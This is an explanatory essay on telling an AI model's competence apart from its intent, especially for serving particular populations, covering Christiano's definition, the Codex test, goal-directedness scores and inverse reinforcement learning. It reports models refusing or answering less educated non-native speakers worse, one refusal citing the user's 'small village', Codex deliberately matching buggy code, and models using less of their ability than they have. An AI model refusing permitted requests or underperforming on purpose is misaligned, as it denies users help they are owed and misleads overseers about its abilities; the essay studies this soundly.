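# Separating competence from intent when an AI model is meant to serve a particular population

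## The difference between trying to serve a group and being able to

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want. Researchers often distinguish between whether a system is trying to do what someone wants, which they call *intent alignment*, and whether it is able to, which they call *competence*. Competence includes the ability to find out what the person wants. Most writing on this distinction is about serving a single person or company, but language models also serve whole populations, such as speakers of a dialect or people with little schooling. When a model serves one of these groups poorly, it matters whether intent or competence is missing. Better data or more capability is the remedy when the model lacks an ability, but a model that has the ability and doesn't use it needs a different remedy.

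### Worse answers for some users

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, ran an experiment in which competence and intent are easy to confuse. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They put a short biography of the supposed user before each question, varying the person's education, English proficiency and country of origin, and also asked the questions without a biography as a control. On TruthfulQA, all three models got significantly fewer answers right when the biography described a less educated person or a non-native speaker. The gaps were smaller on SciQ, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant.

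Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% for the control. The other two models refused these users no more often than they refused the control. In one refusal, Claude told the user that the question seemed to lie outside "your life experiences in your small village".

It seems fairly clear that Claude could have answered the questions it refused. It answered the same questions correctly when a different biography came first, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that it "clearly knows the correct answer". The biography changed the model's *disposition*, meaning what it tends to do with the abilities it has. The term makes no claim about mental states. In one refusal, Claude said that it did not want to guess and mislead the user. If that reason can be taken at face value, which is very uncertain, the model was trying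 to help and had misjudged what this person needed. The wrong answers are harder to interpret, because a model that picks a popular misconception for a less educated user may be withholding an answer it knows, or it may be treating the biography as a clue about what sort of text usually comes next.

A *base model* has been through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A *post-trained model* is a base model that developers have trained further to act as an assistant, usually on example answers and then on people's ratings of its answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that both stages contribute to the problem. The text may carry people's prejudices against non-native speakers, and raters who know little about a subject probably reward answers that confirm what they already believe. They did not test either explanation.

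They also warn that a language model wrote many of the biographies, and that these may be caricatures. A newer audit, *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), found differences in tone across eight identity groups but no refusals. Its prompts asked for career advice, though, which has no answer key to check whether one group got worse answers.

### Apples and oranges

The usual statement of this distinction comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He has in mind a human assistant who is trying their hardest but may still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or know too little about H's preferences. More knowledge would make them a better assistant, but not a more aligned one in Christiano's sense.

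Christiano uses the phrase "trying to do what H wants" in the *de dicto* sense, meaning that A aims to do "whatever H wants" and can be wrong about what that is. On the *de re* reading, A must be trying to do the specific thing H in fact wants. Suppose H prefers oranges, but A believes H likes apples and goes out to buy some. A is aligned in Christiano's sense, even though on the de re reading it is not trying to do what H wants. An aligned A would also consider whether to ask first, weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it is and how annoying H would find the question. It can misjudge this too and remain aligned.

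This standard is generous because it counts an assistant as aligned if it tries to do what a person wants, even when it misjudges what that is. If Claude held back because it mistakenly thought the villager would rather have no answer than a doubtful one, it would be aligned but a bad assistant.

Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise". He points out that a system's motives can't simply be inferred from the objective its training optimised, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and it would be wrong to call that their motive. Later researchers have tried to replace "trying" with quantities they can measure. Christiano finds "what H wants" even more problematic. He also allows that if an assistant's ability is so low that it can't recognise H or communicate with H, it may make no sense to ask whether it is aligned with H. This is a corner case for a single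 operator but less so for populations, because a model can be highly capable in general and barely follow a language that few people write. The relevant ability there is *group-specific competence*, which is competence measured on one group's own language, circumstances and values.

### Why cut the problem there

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, responded to the post in 2018 by comparing Christiano's division with an older one, which Shah called the definition-optimization decomposition. In the older one, researchers first define the behaviour they want from an AI system and then work out how to obtain it. Shah read Christiano as proposing a motivation-competence decomposition, in which we first build a system that is trying to do what we want and then make it competent enough to succeed.

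Shah preferred Christiano's division mainly because he thought the problems left after researchers had solved motivation would be less dangerous. A well-motivated system still makes mistakes, and it might even build a successor that is not aligned, but Shah thought such mistakes much less likely to cause something like human extinction. A slightly wrong definition is more dangerous. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone optimises hard for it, so a powerful optimiser can turn a small error in the definition into a very bad outcome. Shah expected slightly wrong motivation to do damage more gradually. He added that people already manage the motivation part, since it's easy to imagine a person who sincerely wants to help, even if it's hard to imagine one who could derive the optimal behaviour for somebody else's goals. He conceded that few people had worked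 on the proposal and that it was informal, whereas the older approach could use the mathematics of expected utility.

Christiano agreed about the priority. He wrote that broader definitions of alignment include many subproblems that he considered much less urgent and that probably need different techniques.

A more recent Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), follows much the same ordering. It separates *misalignment*, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, from *mistakes*, where the system does not know that its outputs would cause harm the developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of scope because, they argue, testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well when there is no adversary. They define "knowingly" very broadly, to include an "instinctive" bias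 that a model has learned, so a habit of talking down to some users might well count as misalignment.

But their ranking concerns harms "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", just as Shah's earlier argument concerned extinction. Neither argument implies that incompetence is the smaller problem when someone asks a chatbot about a medicine and gets a wrong answer. Inability could easily do as much damage to a badly served population as bad intent, so working on intent first needs a separate justification in such cases.

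### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, found the decomposition useful but objected to the priorities that came with it. It moves problems he considers urgent from "alignment" to "competence", with the suggestion that they matter less. His examples included helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems. A well-meaning system could corrupt people's values without noticing. It might put people in situations so new that their moral habits give no sensible answer, or, at their own request, produce moral arguments that are very persuasive but wrong. Dai considered the risk from this sort of corruption about as serious as the risk from badly motivated AI.

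Christiano granted that a definition is a bad way to set research priorities. He kept the definition anyway because the problems seemed to him different in kind, and he wanted to discuss them separately before comparing their importance. He said that alignment was more urgent for quantitative and contingent reasons. He gave better than a one-in-three chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within twenty "subjective" years, and guessed that misalignment would destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value in those scenarios. He thought work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective.

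Dai also asked how badly a system could misjudge someone's values and still count as trying to do what they want. Christiano gave clear cases on either side but no sharp line between them. A system that overlooks a moral problem is making an error, while one that secretly plots against its operator is not aligned, since it knows the operator would object and hides the plan for that reason.

Shah thought that solving the urgent problem, motivation, would solve much of the rest, because a well-motivated system should easily realise that it ought to help people understand their values and avoid drastic, irreversible actions until they do. Dai agreed that a system could easily realise this, but replied that actually helping people understand their values seemed much harder.

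Dai's reply looks right for populations. Developers might build a model disposed to serve a farming community, and nearly all the difficulty could still lie in learning what the community wants. Christiano's definition treats that difficulty as a matter of competence. That is fine as long as nobody infers that a generally more capable model will automatically have this competence.

### What "aligned with a population" can mean

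Christiano's H is a single operator. Before separating competence from intent, *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) asks whether the target should be an individual, a group, a company, a country or all of humanity. It then asks what the target's objectives are, and lists candidates from the philosopher Iason Gabriel that range from plain instructions through revealed preferences and well-being to the values of a society. The paper takes the individual as the simplest case and states the intent alignment problem in terms of what "a human" wants.

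With a population in H's place, "aligned" can mean at least three different things, and competence and intent change their content with each.

One is *answering as the group would*. Survey researchers mostly use this meaning. They put a poll question to a model, record how probable each answer is, and compare the result with the shares of people who chose each answer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) does this with no added context, which gives the model's default opinions, and again with demographic information in the prompt, which tests whether the model can adapt to a group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the goal as

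$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer and $g$ the group, and the two sides give the probability of that answer from the model and from the humans. The closeness of the match is *distributional alignment*. Competence here is knowledge of how opinion in the group divides. Intent is the disposition to answer from that knowledge instead of from the model's defaults.

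Christiano's definition can be applied to a group by letting H be the group, though a group may want several incompatible things at once. Intent keeps its de dicto sense, so the model tries to do what the group wants, whatever that turns out to be. Competence now includes finding out what the group wants, which asking people can only partly reveal. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) relies on respondents' spontaneous answers and cautions that these probably omit what people take for granted. Someone who asks for "factual" content, for example, may still want interpretation. The respondents were also all English-speaking crowdworkers, and only one African country was represented.

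The biography experiment concerns a third aim, *serving the group's members as well as anyone else*. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) calls this first-person fairness, meaning fairness towards the person using the chatbot rather than towards the people whose résumés that person might ask it to screen. Here competence means group-specific competence, and intent means the disposition to use all of it whoever is asking. Kenton and colleagues list uneven performance across groups of speakers among the important issues outside their scope, so a model could fully satisfy their account of alignment and still serve the group's members worse than other people.

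Different meanings of serving a group can require opposite answers. Suppose a false belief about vaccines is common in some community. A model that answers as the community would has to repeat the belief, while one that serves its members as well as it serves anyone else has to correct it. What the community wants is an empirical question, though accurate information seems a good guess.

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), prompting models to play a member of a culture brought them closer to that culture on a standard questionnaire, but not consistently in open-ended answers. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that no single user encounters the spread of a model's answers across all users. If its users were representative, a model that merely agreed with each of them would reproduce the population's opinions perfectly, even if it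 had no information about the population.

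## Definitions that measure intent against capability

Christiano left the word "trying" informal. Researchers who want to measure it have mostly compared what a model can do with what it does, and attributed the shortfall to disposition. Similarly, a student who does well on a practice paper but badly in an exam on the same material probably didn't try very hard in the exam. But the student may have been so nervous that they temporarily lost the ability, and a language model's shortfall may also reflect a temporary loss of ability.

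### Code worse than the model can write

Codex was a family of OpenAI language models with extra training on public code from GitHub. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) included an appendix on alignment in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* because they wanted to detect problems that would stay the same or get worse as models became more capable. They start from the informal definition of intent alignment, though they admit it's unclear whether a model like Codex has intent at all. Given how OpenAI trained Codex, they find it more natural to describe it as "trying" to continue the text in front of it than as "trying" to help the user. If this description is right, Codex should continue confused code with more confused code, and insecure code with more insecure code, even when it can write something better.

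To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues had to define "able." They call a model *capable* of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even a latent one, and they give two conditions, either of which is enough to show this. The first is that someone can get the model to do the task through *elicitation*, which means using better prompts, further training on far less data than the original training used, or another technique that draws out an ability instead of adding one. The second is that the model can do another task that is known to require this one. For example, a model that reliably answers questions about a Yoruba text must be able to read Yoruba.

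Their test for misalignment builds on this. Suppose a model outputs B when the user would prefer A. The model is intent misaligned if

- it is capable of outputting A instead, and
- it is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned. Chen and colleagues say in a footnote that the definition has various problems they don't have room to discuss.

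The condition about distinguishing makes the Codex test stricter than Christiano's definition. If his well-meaning apple buyer had seen H choose oranges every morning and could have worked out the preference, it would be misaligned by the Codex test. Similarly, even if Claude meant well when it refused questions in the biography experiment, it fails the test if it could recognise that people who ask science questions generally want them answered. The Codex test therefore treats carelessness about what someone wants as a failure of intent, while Christiano treats it as a failure of competence.

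Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 158 problems from HumanEval, their set of short hand-written Python exercises. Each problem has a description of the function to write, a reference solution and automatic tests. For 30 of these problems, they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error or a single mistyped character. Codex attempted each problem after seeing either three other problems with correct solutions, three with subtly buggy solutions, or no examples. Some prompts also included a comment with an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs.

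Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Even with no examples, Codex did significantly worse than it could, judging by its performance after correct examples.

Chen and colleagues conclude that Codex is misaligned. The growing gap fits their view that the model continues whatever text it sees, because a larger model should be better at detecting that the text so far is poor and matching it. But part of the growth may be arithmetic, since a small model that solves very few problems under the best conditions has a score that can't drop much.

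To show that Codex could tell when a user wants correct code, they also assumed that someone could easily fine-tune it to detect the instruction. That's very plausible for a fixed comment in a program, and nearly everyone who asks for code wants it to work. It would be a much bigger assumption for a wish that the user had not written down.

The caveat that Chen and colleagues consider most important is that buggy code may impair the model's performance if it is sufficiently unlike anything in the training data. The model would then be incapable of writing good code after such a prompt, and the experiment would have shown a lack of robustness instead of a lack of good intent. They think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose common bugs, which usually let a program run but give a wrong answer.

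This reply works fairly well for Codex, but it doesn't automatically apply to other experiments. A paragraph about a villager's life is much odder before a science question than an off-by-one error is in a program, so the wrong answers that Poole-Dayan and colleagues recorded might partly come from confusion. The refusals are harder to explain this way, because a fluent refusal that mentions the user's village doesn't look like the output of a confused model.

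It is also hard to decide how much help an elicitation technique may give. Codex-S, a version of Codex with additional training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems when it had one attempt at each. When it had 100 attempts, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. Picking out the correct attempt requires the tests, which the model doesn't have, so it would be odd to conclude that the model was capable of 77.5% and was holding back. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability, and this solved 44.5%. How far Codex-S falls short of its ability depends on which of these two figures is used as the ceiling. The shortfall is 6.8 percentage points if the ceiling is 44.5%, and 39.8 points if it is 77.5%.

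### The share of its ability that a model uses

The Codex test gives a verdict of misaligned or not proven. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted a number. They define *goal-directedness* as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities towards a goal that someone has given it. Earlier AI research often equated goal-directedness with success at the task, which they think is more informative about ability. In simplified notation, their formula is

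$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{actual}} - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{ceiling}} - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $\bar{R}$ is an average *return*, or total score on the task. $\bar{R}_{\text{actual}}$ is the agent's average return under its own policy, the rule it uses to choose actions given what it sees. $\bar{R}_{\text{random}}$ is the average return it would get by picking actions at random, and $\bar{R}_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the highest average return that an agent with the same level of ability could reach.

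Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices give 15 centimetres on average, a model this skilled could reach 18, and it actually reaches 17. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or two thirds. If the model were less skilled and could reach 17 at most, the same tower would give a score of 1. So a weak model can perform a task badly and still be fully goal-directed, as long as it uses all of its ability. A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its ability.

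The hard part is estimating the best performance a model is capable of. Everitt and colleagues choose tasks that break down into subtasks, test a model on each subtask separately, and calculate how well it would do on the full task if it applied the same skill there.

The simplest example uses a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It isn't given the heights, but it can measure any block any number of times. The measurement error has a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height, and the prompt states that repeated measurements will improve the estimate. A single reading of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, and averaging four readings halves that error.

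The relevant subtask is estimating a height. In a separate test, the model measures one block as often as it wants and gives an estimate, and the researchers record the error. They then simulate an agent that measures every block in the tower task as accurately as the model did in this test. Each simulation adds a recorded error to each block's true height, selects the two blocks that now look tallest, and records their true combined height. The average over 10,000 simulations is the ceiling, and picking two blocks at random gives the baseline. The model's score comes from the towers it builds in the full task.

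Three more tasks follow the same plan. In the first, the model knows the blocks' heights and has to divide them into two towers of nearly equal height. It has to think of possible arrangements, evaluate them and select the best, and Everitt and colleagues test each ability separately. In the second, the model also has to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and unrelated Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. In the third, it has to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

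### Which models fell short

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. These models are now old, and their exact ranking matters less than the pattern in the results. The team also tried "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

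Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, followed closely by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even the top two seemed to fall slightly short of full goal-directedness on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the difference could be chance. Several models used their full ability on the task of dividing blocks of known height.

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o show most clearly how the measure separates effort from success. Both were almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task. On the larger task, which included the same building, they did no better than the other models, so their goal-directedness was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not do the larger task perfectly either, but they built about as well there as they had in isolation, and their goal-directedness scores were very high.

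When models fell short, it was often because they took too few measurements. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 11.32 centimetres for one, though no block in this world is taller than 10. It said it should probably measure each block several times, then wrote "for now, I'll proceed" and built a suboptimal pair of towers.

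A model that takes fewer measurements isn't always slacking. In another run with four blocks, the same model measured each block once, concluded that two were clearly taller, measured only those two again, and built the best possible tower. It had no reason to measure the short blocks again. Everitt and colleagues similarly acknowledge that fewer measurements might have been justified if the models had still arranged the blocks optimally, but report that most did not. Their formula uses the height of the towers, not the number of measurements, so it doesn't penalise a model for skipping measurements it doesn't need.

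Everitt and colleagues also checked whether long conversations explained the models' weaker performance on the full task, since models often do worse as their input grows. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation, so that the text was at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when given the whole task at once. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which seemed to do worse because of the length itself. For the other Gemini models, this is good evidence that the ability was still there. The Codex experiment lacked this kind of check, and Everitt and colleagues did not run it on the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

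On the tower task, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it. But even with encouragement, the model did much worse than its measuring skill allowed. Everitt and colleagues found that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order by how often they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. The researchers take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. However, all the tasks involve blocks, and the researchers say that establishing the measure properly would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

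The estimate of the ceiling relies on two assumptions. The first is that a model understands how the subtasks fit together, since otherwise poor planning looks like poor effort. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The second is that a model stays on task more easily during a short subtask than during a long one. If a model makes equally little effort on both, the estimated ceiling is too low and the model looks more diligent than it is.

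A model can also have low goal-directedness without bad intent. The formula measures effort towards the goal in the prompt, but developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could be following the developer's wishes at the expense of the user's. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, who always weigh an explicit goal against others, such as saving energy.

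### The mouse, the stone and the cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has on its own.

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise an earlier measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it optimises some goal. The standard illustration is a mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze. When Rajcic and Søgaard remove the cheese, every route is equally good, so they can't tell a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering about. They get a similar result when they replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move, although they allow that MacDermott and colleagues may already have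 an answer to this case. In another variant, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. All these examples make it hard to distinguish having a goal from being able to affect whether it comes about.

Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the method of Everitt and colleagues could in theory handle such cases, because it compares an agent's performance with the best its own abilities allow. A stone can do no better than random, so the numerator and denominator of the formula are both zero and the score is undefined, which seems right for a stone.

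Their objection about the content of goals is harder to answer. A goal can always be described in more detail, and behaviour often doesn't settle which description is correct. A mouse that goes for a piece of cheese might want that piece or any cheese, and we may not know whether it would still go for the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. A tennis player who wants to win behaves very much like one who wants to win within an hour.

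Everitt and colleagues can avoid this problem because they choose the goal themselves. They ask for a tall tower in the prompt and score its height in centimetres, so they only need to know how much of its ability the model uses towards that score. It doesn't matter whether the model wants a tall tower or wants to please the user. But we can't learn from their results what a model is trying to do when nobody has specified a goal so exactly. This is a considerable limitation for anyone interested in Christiano's sense of alignment, since there is no agreed scoring rule for "what H wants".

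Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. One sees the other walk away from it and has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, that is, whether the bad performance comes from intent or incompetence. To decide, it has to reason about the other mouse's reasoning, which may include reasoning about the first mouse's, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. Everitt and colleagues would recommend testing the rival's sense of smell separately, which seems like good advice if the rival doesn't also bluff during the test.

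Even for a fixed goal, the scores depend partly on the observer. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a task can often be divided into subtasks in more than one way, and that a model may look fully goal-directed on one division and not on another. The stable order of the models across tasks suggests that the scores reflect a real property of the models, but it doesn't show that a particular score is correct. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using such measures as practical tools as long as researchers make the assumptions explicit, so the two sides are closer than the title of the objection suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard would still rather put agents in realistic simulations and watch how they behave over time, without first deciding what the agents' goals are.

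### When a model "knows"

The DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues separates misalignment from mistakes based on the system's knowledge, rather than how much of its ability it uses. The paper's full definition drops the usual requirement that a system be able to report its knowledge. Under this definition, behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in the process that trained it.

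A factor that the model can't put into words still qualifies if researchers could train a *probe* to predict it from the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier, and activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes input. Shah and colleagues compare this to the unconscious biases of a person who can't explain why they judged someone harshly.

The reasons for a mistake are *extrinsic*, meaning that they lie in the system's surroundings. A system might make a joke about death that would normally be funny, with no way to know that the user is at a funeral. A medical system might work only from digital records when the doctors have passed on the crucial information by word of mouth. Shah and colleagues say that making systems more capable is a major part of the remedy, because mistakes come from a lack of capability or information.

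In one example of misalignment under this definition, a system for assessing loans rejects a disproportionate number of applicants from minority groups. The intrinsic reason might be that some part of the model changes its evaluation according to an applicant's protected status. Nobody has to show that the system wishes the applicants harm or is aware of the bias, which makes the definition much easier to apply to ordinary discrimination than one that requires a motive. But the standard is what the designers would endorse, so a habit that serves some users badly isn't misalignment in this sense if the designers are happy with it.

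Probes provide only limited evidence of knowing. A successful probe shows that information about, say, an applicant's background is present in the activations. The definition also requires the harm to occur *because of* that information, and a model may represent many things that don't influence its answer. To establish the connection, researchers would need to change the internal representation and see whether the decision changes too.

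A failed probe also doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, although every network had learned its task. They think this is because networks can realise the same goal in many different ways. Their probes read raw weights rather than activations, so the experiment is only loosely relevant to what Shah and colleagues propose, but it illustrates how a probe can miss something a network has learned.

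The boundary between mistakes and misalignment can also move. Shah and colleagues classify it as a mistake when an AI system takes a sarcastic remark seriously and recommends glue for keeping cheese on a pizza. If a probe could detect the sarcasm in the model's activations, the same recommendation would start to look like misalignment. Inability caused by bad training data is even harder to classify. Suppose a model writes poorly in some language because most of its examples were clumsy machine translations. Shah and colleagues list incorrect training data among the intrinsic reasons, which suggests misalignment, but the model lacks an ability, which suggests a mistake. They say that their risk areas may overlap and are meant to group problems with similar remedies. For that purpose, it seems better to treat this model as incapable, since it needs better text in the language and has no hidden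 skill to draw out.

### Intention as closeness to the best policy

A related measure comes from research on accountability. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, consider a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian, and ask whether the car's behaviour is evidence that it aimed for the collision. They describe the situation as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, and the probability that an action in one state leads to each of the others. Their *intention-quotient* for a state $s$ is

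$$\rho_\pi(s) = \frac{P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)}$$

where $P_\pi(s)$ is the probability of a collision if the car follows its actual policy $\pi$ from that state. $P_{\min}(s)$ and $P_{\max}(s)$ are the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy in a comparison set would produce. If these are 0.1 and 0.9 and the car's own policy gives 0.3, the quotient is 0.25, which is weak evidence of intention.

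Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the denominator the *scope of agency*. When it is small, the car could hardly have influenced the outcome. The black hole would be an extreme case. They draw no conclusion from such a scenario alone, and then examine variations on it, such as one in which the pedestrian is visible earlier. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes the same two quantities for working out who is responsible after an autonomous system causes unintended harm.

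This resembles the formula for goal-directedness, but the ceiling is the best policy in a set the analyst has chosen, not the best this particular agent could manage. A clumsy agent that tries hard to reach a goal can therefore get the same low score as a skilled agent that doesn't care about it. Because real agents have imperfect sensors and limited computing power, Cano Córdoba and colleagues accept a quotient somewhat below 1 as evidence of intention. Restricting the comparison set to policies the agent can carry out would bring the measure close to that of Everitt and colleagues, but the analyst would then also need to estimate the agent's ability.

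### What each definition needs

| Definition | Where the estimate of capability comes from | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Codex test (Chen and colleagues) | The same model's performance with better prompts or a little further training | What the user prefers, and evidence that the model can recognise it |
| Goal-directedness (Everitt and colleagues) | Separate tests on subtasks, combined in a simulation | An explicit goal with a score, and a task that divides into parts |
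| Misalignment and mistakes (Shah and colleagues) | Evidence that the reason for the harm is present in the model or its training | What the designers would endorse |
| Intention-quotient (Cano Córdoba and colleagues) | No estimate for the agent itself, only the best and worst policies in a chosen set | A model of the environment and the agent's policy |

The estimate of capability has to be independent of the behaviour under investigation. If researchers inferred a model's measuring skill from the towers it built, every model would seem to have done its best. The Codex experiment gets an independent estimate by changing the prompt, and the blocks experiment gets one by changing the task. For a model meant to serve a particular population, the estimate would have to come from that population's own language and circumstances, because a general benchmark could overestimate or underestimate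 what the model can do for them.

Errors in estimating a model's capability cause errors in judging its disposition. If the estimate is too high, because the comparison gave the model help or information it normally lacks, inability looks like unwillingness. If the estimate is too low, a model that holds back looks as though it is doing its best.

The second error is harder to rule out. A model that succeeds under some prompt has the ability, at least under that prompt. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the researchers may not have found the right prompt or training examples. An elicitation test can therefore give good evidence that a model could have served someone better and didn't, but weaker evidence that it was unable to.

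## Whether behaviour alone can reveal intent

The Codex test and the goal-directedness formula both infer a model's disposition from how it behaves under different conditions. But a theorem about human preferences implies that no amount of observed behaviour can determine that disposition without further assumptions.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method in which an AI system infers what a person wants from what they do. The method usually assumes that people choose the best available action, apart from random mistakes. Real people also make systematic mistakes, so the system has to infer what they want and how they are irrational at the same time.

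Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using two functions. The *reward function* $R$ gives a score to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The *planner* $p$ turns a reward function into a policy $\pi$, and it contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed policy if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The reward corresponds roughly to intent and the planner to competence. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case for the observer, who already knows the whole policy and so can predict every action. Even then, they prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Someone who loses every game of chess may therefore be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to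 lose, and watching more games won't necessarily show which.

The obvious reply is that most of these planners are absurd and we should prefer a simple explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the thing in question. Applying a planner to a reward produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs come very close to this minimum:

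- The person wants nothing at all, and the planner outputs the observed policy anyway.
- The person wants exactly what they do, and the planner always picks the action with the highest reward.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest reward.

A sensible account of a human being is probably much longer than the absurd pairs, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete account would need to give the strength of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the absurd pairs.

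Even if we exclude the absurd pairs by hand, every sensible pair has a counterpart in which the person wants the opposite and the planner reverses every reward before acting on it. The two reversals cancel out, so the counterpart predicts the same behaviour and is almost as simple.

These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also give only qualitative arguments, not a proof, that the sensible account is complex. But the reversed twin doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to determine what someone wants.

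### A model that answers one group worse

The theorem holds for any policy, so it applies to a language model as well as to a person. Suppose a model answers most people correctly but gives wrong answers to members of group G. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning but inept about G | 1 for a right answer to anyone | Picks the answer that seems right, but misjudges which one that is for members of G |
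| Able but indifferent to G | 1 for a right answer to anyone outside G, 0 for any answer to G | Picks the answer with the highest reward and, if they all tie, the one that takes least work |
| Able and hostile to G | 1 for a right answer to anyone outside G and for a wrong answer to G | Always picks the answer with the highest reward |

If the answers that take the least work are the wrong ones for G, all three models behave identically. The hostile model is an example of the absurd pair in which the agent wants exactly what it does. Its description is short because it doesn't have to explain mistakes separately. An evaluator who looked only for the shortest explanation could easily mistake an inept model for a hostile one.

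More prompts don't solve this on their own, because they only reveal more of the policy, and the theorem holds even when the observer knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann think we need *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these, since they often agree about what somebody wants and where that person is being irrational. Several such assumptions could help with the model that fails G.

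We could assume that an ability carries over from one prompt to another. If the model answers a question correctly when the prompt doesn't mention G, it can presumably still answer correctly when the prompt does, so a wrong answer in the second case is less likely to be due to ineptness. The Codex test relies on this assumption, which fails if mentioning G confuses the model. The assumption also doesn't help with questions that only members of G would ask.

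Another assumption is that a well-meaning model that knows little about G will give better answers once it has the relevant facts, while an indifferent one will not use them. Like Christiano's apple buyer, a well-meaning model should also consider asking when it is unsure. But a model may be unable to use the facts it receives or may not notice that it is ignorant, and its developers may have trained it to answer without asking.

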